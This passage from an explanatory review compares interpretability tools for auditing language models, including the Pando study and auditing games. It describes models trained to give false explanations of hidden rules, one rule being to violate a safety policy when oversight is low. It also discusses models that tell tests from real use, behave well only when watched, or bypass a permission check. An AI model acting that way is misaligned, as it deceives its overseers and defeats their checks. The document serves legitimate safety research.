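The main reason seems to be that the tools describe what is present but not what causes what. Of 479 claims where the edit did change the behaviour, only three had the causal link stated explicitly in the NLA descriptions that Opus chose to read. Weaker hints appeared for 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones, but they mostly repeated information already in the transcript. Adding them to the transcript-only prediction raised the AUROC by 0.001.

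Some of the NLA's descriptions were misleading. When a user asked about streamers' goals on Twitch, a video platform, Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from a default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions suggested that Gemma was listing famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. More generally, the NLA made Opus more likely to answer that an edit would have no effect. Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on the true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on the false ones.

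The SAE result could partly reflect poor labels, because the labels came ready-made from Neuronpedia, but the other two tools don't use feature labels and did no better. The researchers also barred the tools from changing the prompt or the activations, since that would mean running the experiment instead of predicting its result. Their results therefore don't apply to audits that intervene on features.

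### Pando: when the model lies about its reasons

The models in these experiments had no known reason to mislead anyone. In *Pando* (2026), Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues tested tools on models they had trained to lie about their reasons. They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small model, to answer yes or no according to hidden rules. Each question lists ten facts, and the rule uses one to four of them. In one scenario, the model decides whether to violate a safety policy, and its rule might be to violate it when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70.

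A third of the models learned to explain their real rule, and a third learned no explanations. The rest still followed the real rule but learned to give confident, false explanations that named entirely different facts, such as the user's trust score.

The predictor saw ten questions with the model's answers and, in most versions, one further source of evidence. GPT-5.1 used these to write down a rule, and GPT-4.1 applied it to 90 new questions. These are the percentages of answers predicted correctly, each uncertain by about two points:

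| Evidence besides the ten examples | No explanations | Faithful explanations | Misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| SAE features with labels | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Asking the model for its reasons was the most effective method when the model was honest, but did slightly worse than using the examples alone when it wasn't. Gradients and relevance patching helped in all three cases. Gradients measure how much the answer would shift if the model's representation of a fact changed slightly, and relevance patching is a related method that traces the answer back to the facts that contributed to it. SAE labels didn't help in any of the cases.

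The SAE labels may have been accurate. A feature labelled "colours" fires when a question mentions a car's colour, whether or not the model's decision depends on that colour. Zhong and colleagues found that whether a fact belonged to the rule explained 56% of the variation in scores for relevance patching, but at most about 2% for the SAE methods. A label can therefore deserve a high score for predicting a feature's activations without helping anyone predict what the model will do.

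Zhong and colleagues also derive a limit on how much any tool can help:

$$0\le \mathrm{Acc}(D,V,W)-\mathrm{Acc}(D,V)\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,I(Y;W\mid D,V,X)}$$

Here $\mathrm{Acc}$ is the accuracy of the best possible predictor, $D$ is the set of examples, $V$ is the model's own explanation and $W$ is the tool's output. $I$ is the information that $W$ adds about the answer $Y$ to a new question $X$, beyond what the predictor already has. If a tool adds 0.005 nats (a unit of information), accuracy can rise by at most five percentage points. If it only repeats what is already in the examples or the explanation, accuracy can't rise. A real predictor can also get worse, as Gemini did with the NLA, because it may use parts of the output that it should ignore.

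Relevance patching's success is less impressive when compared with a simple program that Zhong and colleagues also tested. The program used the fact that the rules were decision trees, but its only data were the ten examples. It scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three cases, and relevance patching scored 0.2 to 3.1 points higher. Relevance patching was clearly better at identifying which facts mattered, with an F1 of 78% against the program's 68% on models without explanations.

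*Pando* also has limits as a test of SAEs. The SAEs came from an existing collection for Gemma 2, so they may have had no feature for a rule the model learned later. The models were small and their rules simple. Zhong and colleagues argue that this simplicity makes the failures more informative, since tools that do poorly here are unlikely to succeed in a real audit. That seems reasonable for rules about visible facts, but real deception may take other forms.

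### Why the same tools helped in auditing games

In an auditing game, researchers fine-tune a model to hide something, such as an objective or a secret word, and measure whether a tool helps an auditor find it. Karvonen and colleagues think their three tools had helped in such games because of what the models had been trained to hide.

A hidden word can show up in the activations even when it appears nowhere in the conversation, as in the experiments with secret words. An auditor can find it by listing the concepts that a tool reports and crossing off those already in the text. This doesn't work for Gemma's coding mistake, because the names of the two parameters that caused it were in the prompt. The auditor had to work out that these names mattered more than everything else there.

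SAE labels didn't help with the implanted rules in *Pando*, probably because every question showed all ten facts and the auditor had to learn which ones the model used. This suggests that the important difference isn't whether researchers implanted the behaviour. The tools may be good at finding content that is missing from the text but bad at showing which visible content affects the answer. This is only a hypothesis, since the studies used different models and tasks.

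Real deception could resemble either case. A model pursuing a goal nobody has mentioned might have an out-of-place concept in its activations, while one that behaves well only because the prompt describes close oversight would look more like *Pando*. Auditing games may also be too easy, because narrow fine-tuning can leave unusually strong traces. Karvonen and colleagues cite work showing that the results depend heavily on how researchers trained the model, so a goal that emerged from ordinary training might be harder to detect.

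### Finding leads and supporting safety claims

Supporters of these methods say that scores and labels are useful for generating leads, even if they aren't reliable enough to settle anything. For an auditor with 100,000 features, labels that predict activations are a better starting point than labels that don't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues followed this approach in their audit of Claude Opus 4.6. They say in the Transformer Circuits Thread that they checked their NLA case studies with other methods, including varying the prompt and inspecting the training data.

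Karvonen and colleagues question how much the NLA contributed to those cases. They gave two older Claude models a description of each of the four behaviours, without its cause, and asked for the five most likely explanations. The cause the NLA had revealed was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts, for every behaviour and both models. So when someone has already noticed a behaviour, a language model can often suggest the same cause without access to activations. The test doesn't cover searching many transcripts for behaviour no one has noticed, and Karvonen and colleagues accept that tools may be useful there.

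On the stricter view, a score should not count towards a safety claim without independent tests of behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues come close to this in a post about their results, recommending that auditors treat causal claims from tools only as "suggestive evidence". They point out that many statements about a model's beliefs contain an unstated prediction. For example, finding that a model thought it was allowed to bypass a permission check is reassuring only if the model would have stopped had it known it wasn't allowed. They also note that most case studies in system cards don't show what an auditor could have concluded from the transcript alone.

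A deceptive model may behave well during a test. In findings included in Anthropic's card for Opus 5, the UK AI Security Institute reported that the model could tell real transcripts from artificial imitations with 95% accuracy when it saw them in pairs. The institute therefore can't be confident that good behaviour in its tests reflects behaviour in real use. In a commentary published with *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, one of the CHIVE researchers argues that interpretability has the most to offer where behavioural tests are hardest, such as when a model refrains from harm only because it suspects it is being tested and doesn't say so. The CHIVE experiments didn't cover such cases, because every behaviour in them had a cause that the researchers could test by editing the prompt.

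This is a good reason to keep developing the tools, but the difficulty of testing behaviour doesn't make a label more reliable. The two views can be reconciled, because a lead needs weaker evidence than a reassurance. A worrying label can be worth following up even if most such labels are false alarms. A reassuring claim has to rule out problems in the few labels that matter, which neither a high average nor a clean sample of 1,000 can do. In practice, risk assessments so far seem to rely more on behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raises the assessed risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

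When ordinary behavioural tests aren't enough, auditors can intervene on a feature, for example by suppressing one labelled "awareness of being tested", and see whether the model behaves worse. If it does, its good behaviour may have depended on suspecting a test. If nothing changes, either the suspicion didn't matter or the label was wrong, and an auditor who trusts the label will draw the reassuring conclusion that the suspicion didn't matter. It would therefore make sense to try the intervention first on transcripts where the model openly says it suspects a test. If suppressing the feature doesn't make those remarks less common, a lack of effect elsewhere is very weak evidence that the suspicion didn't matter.
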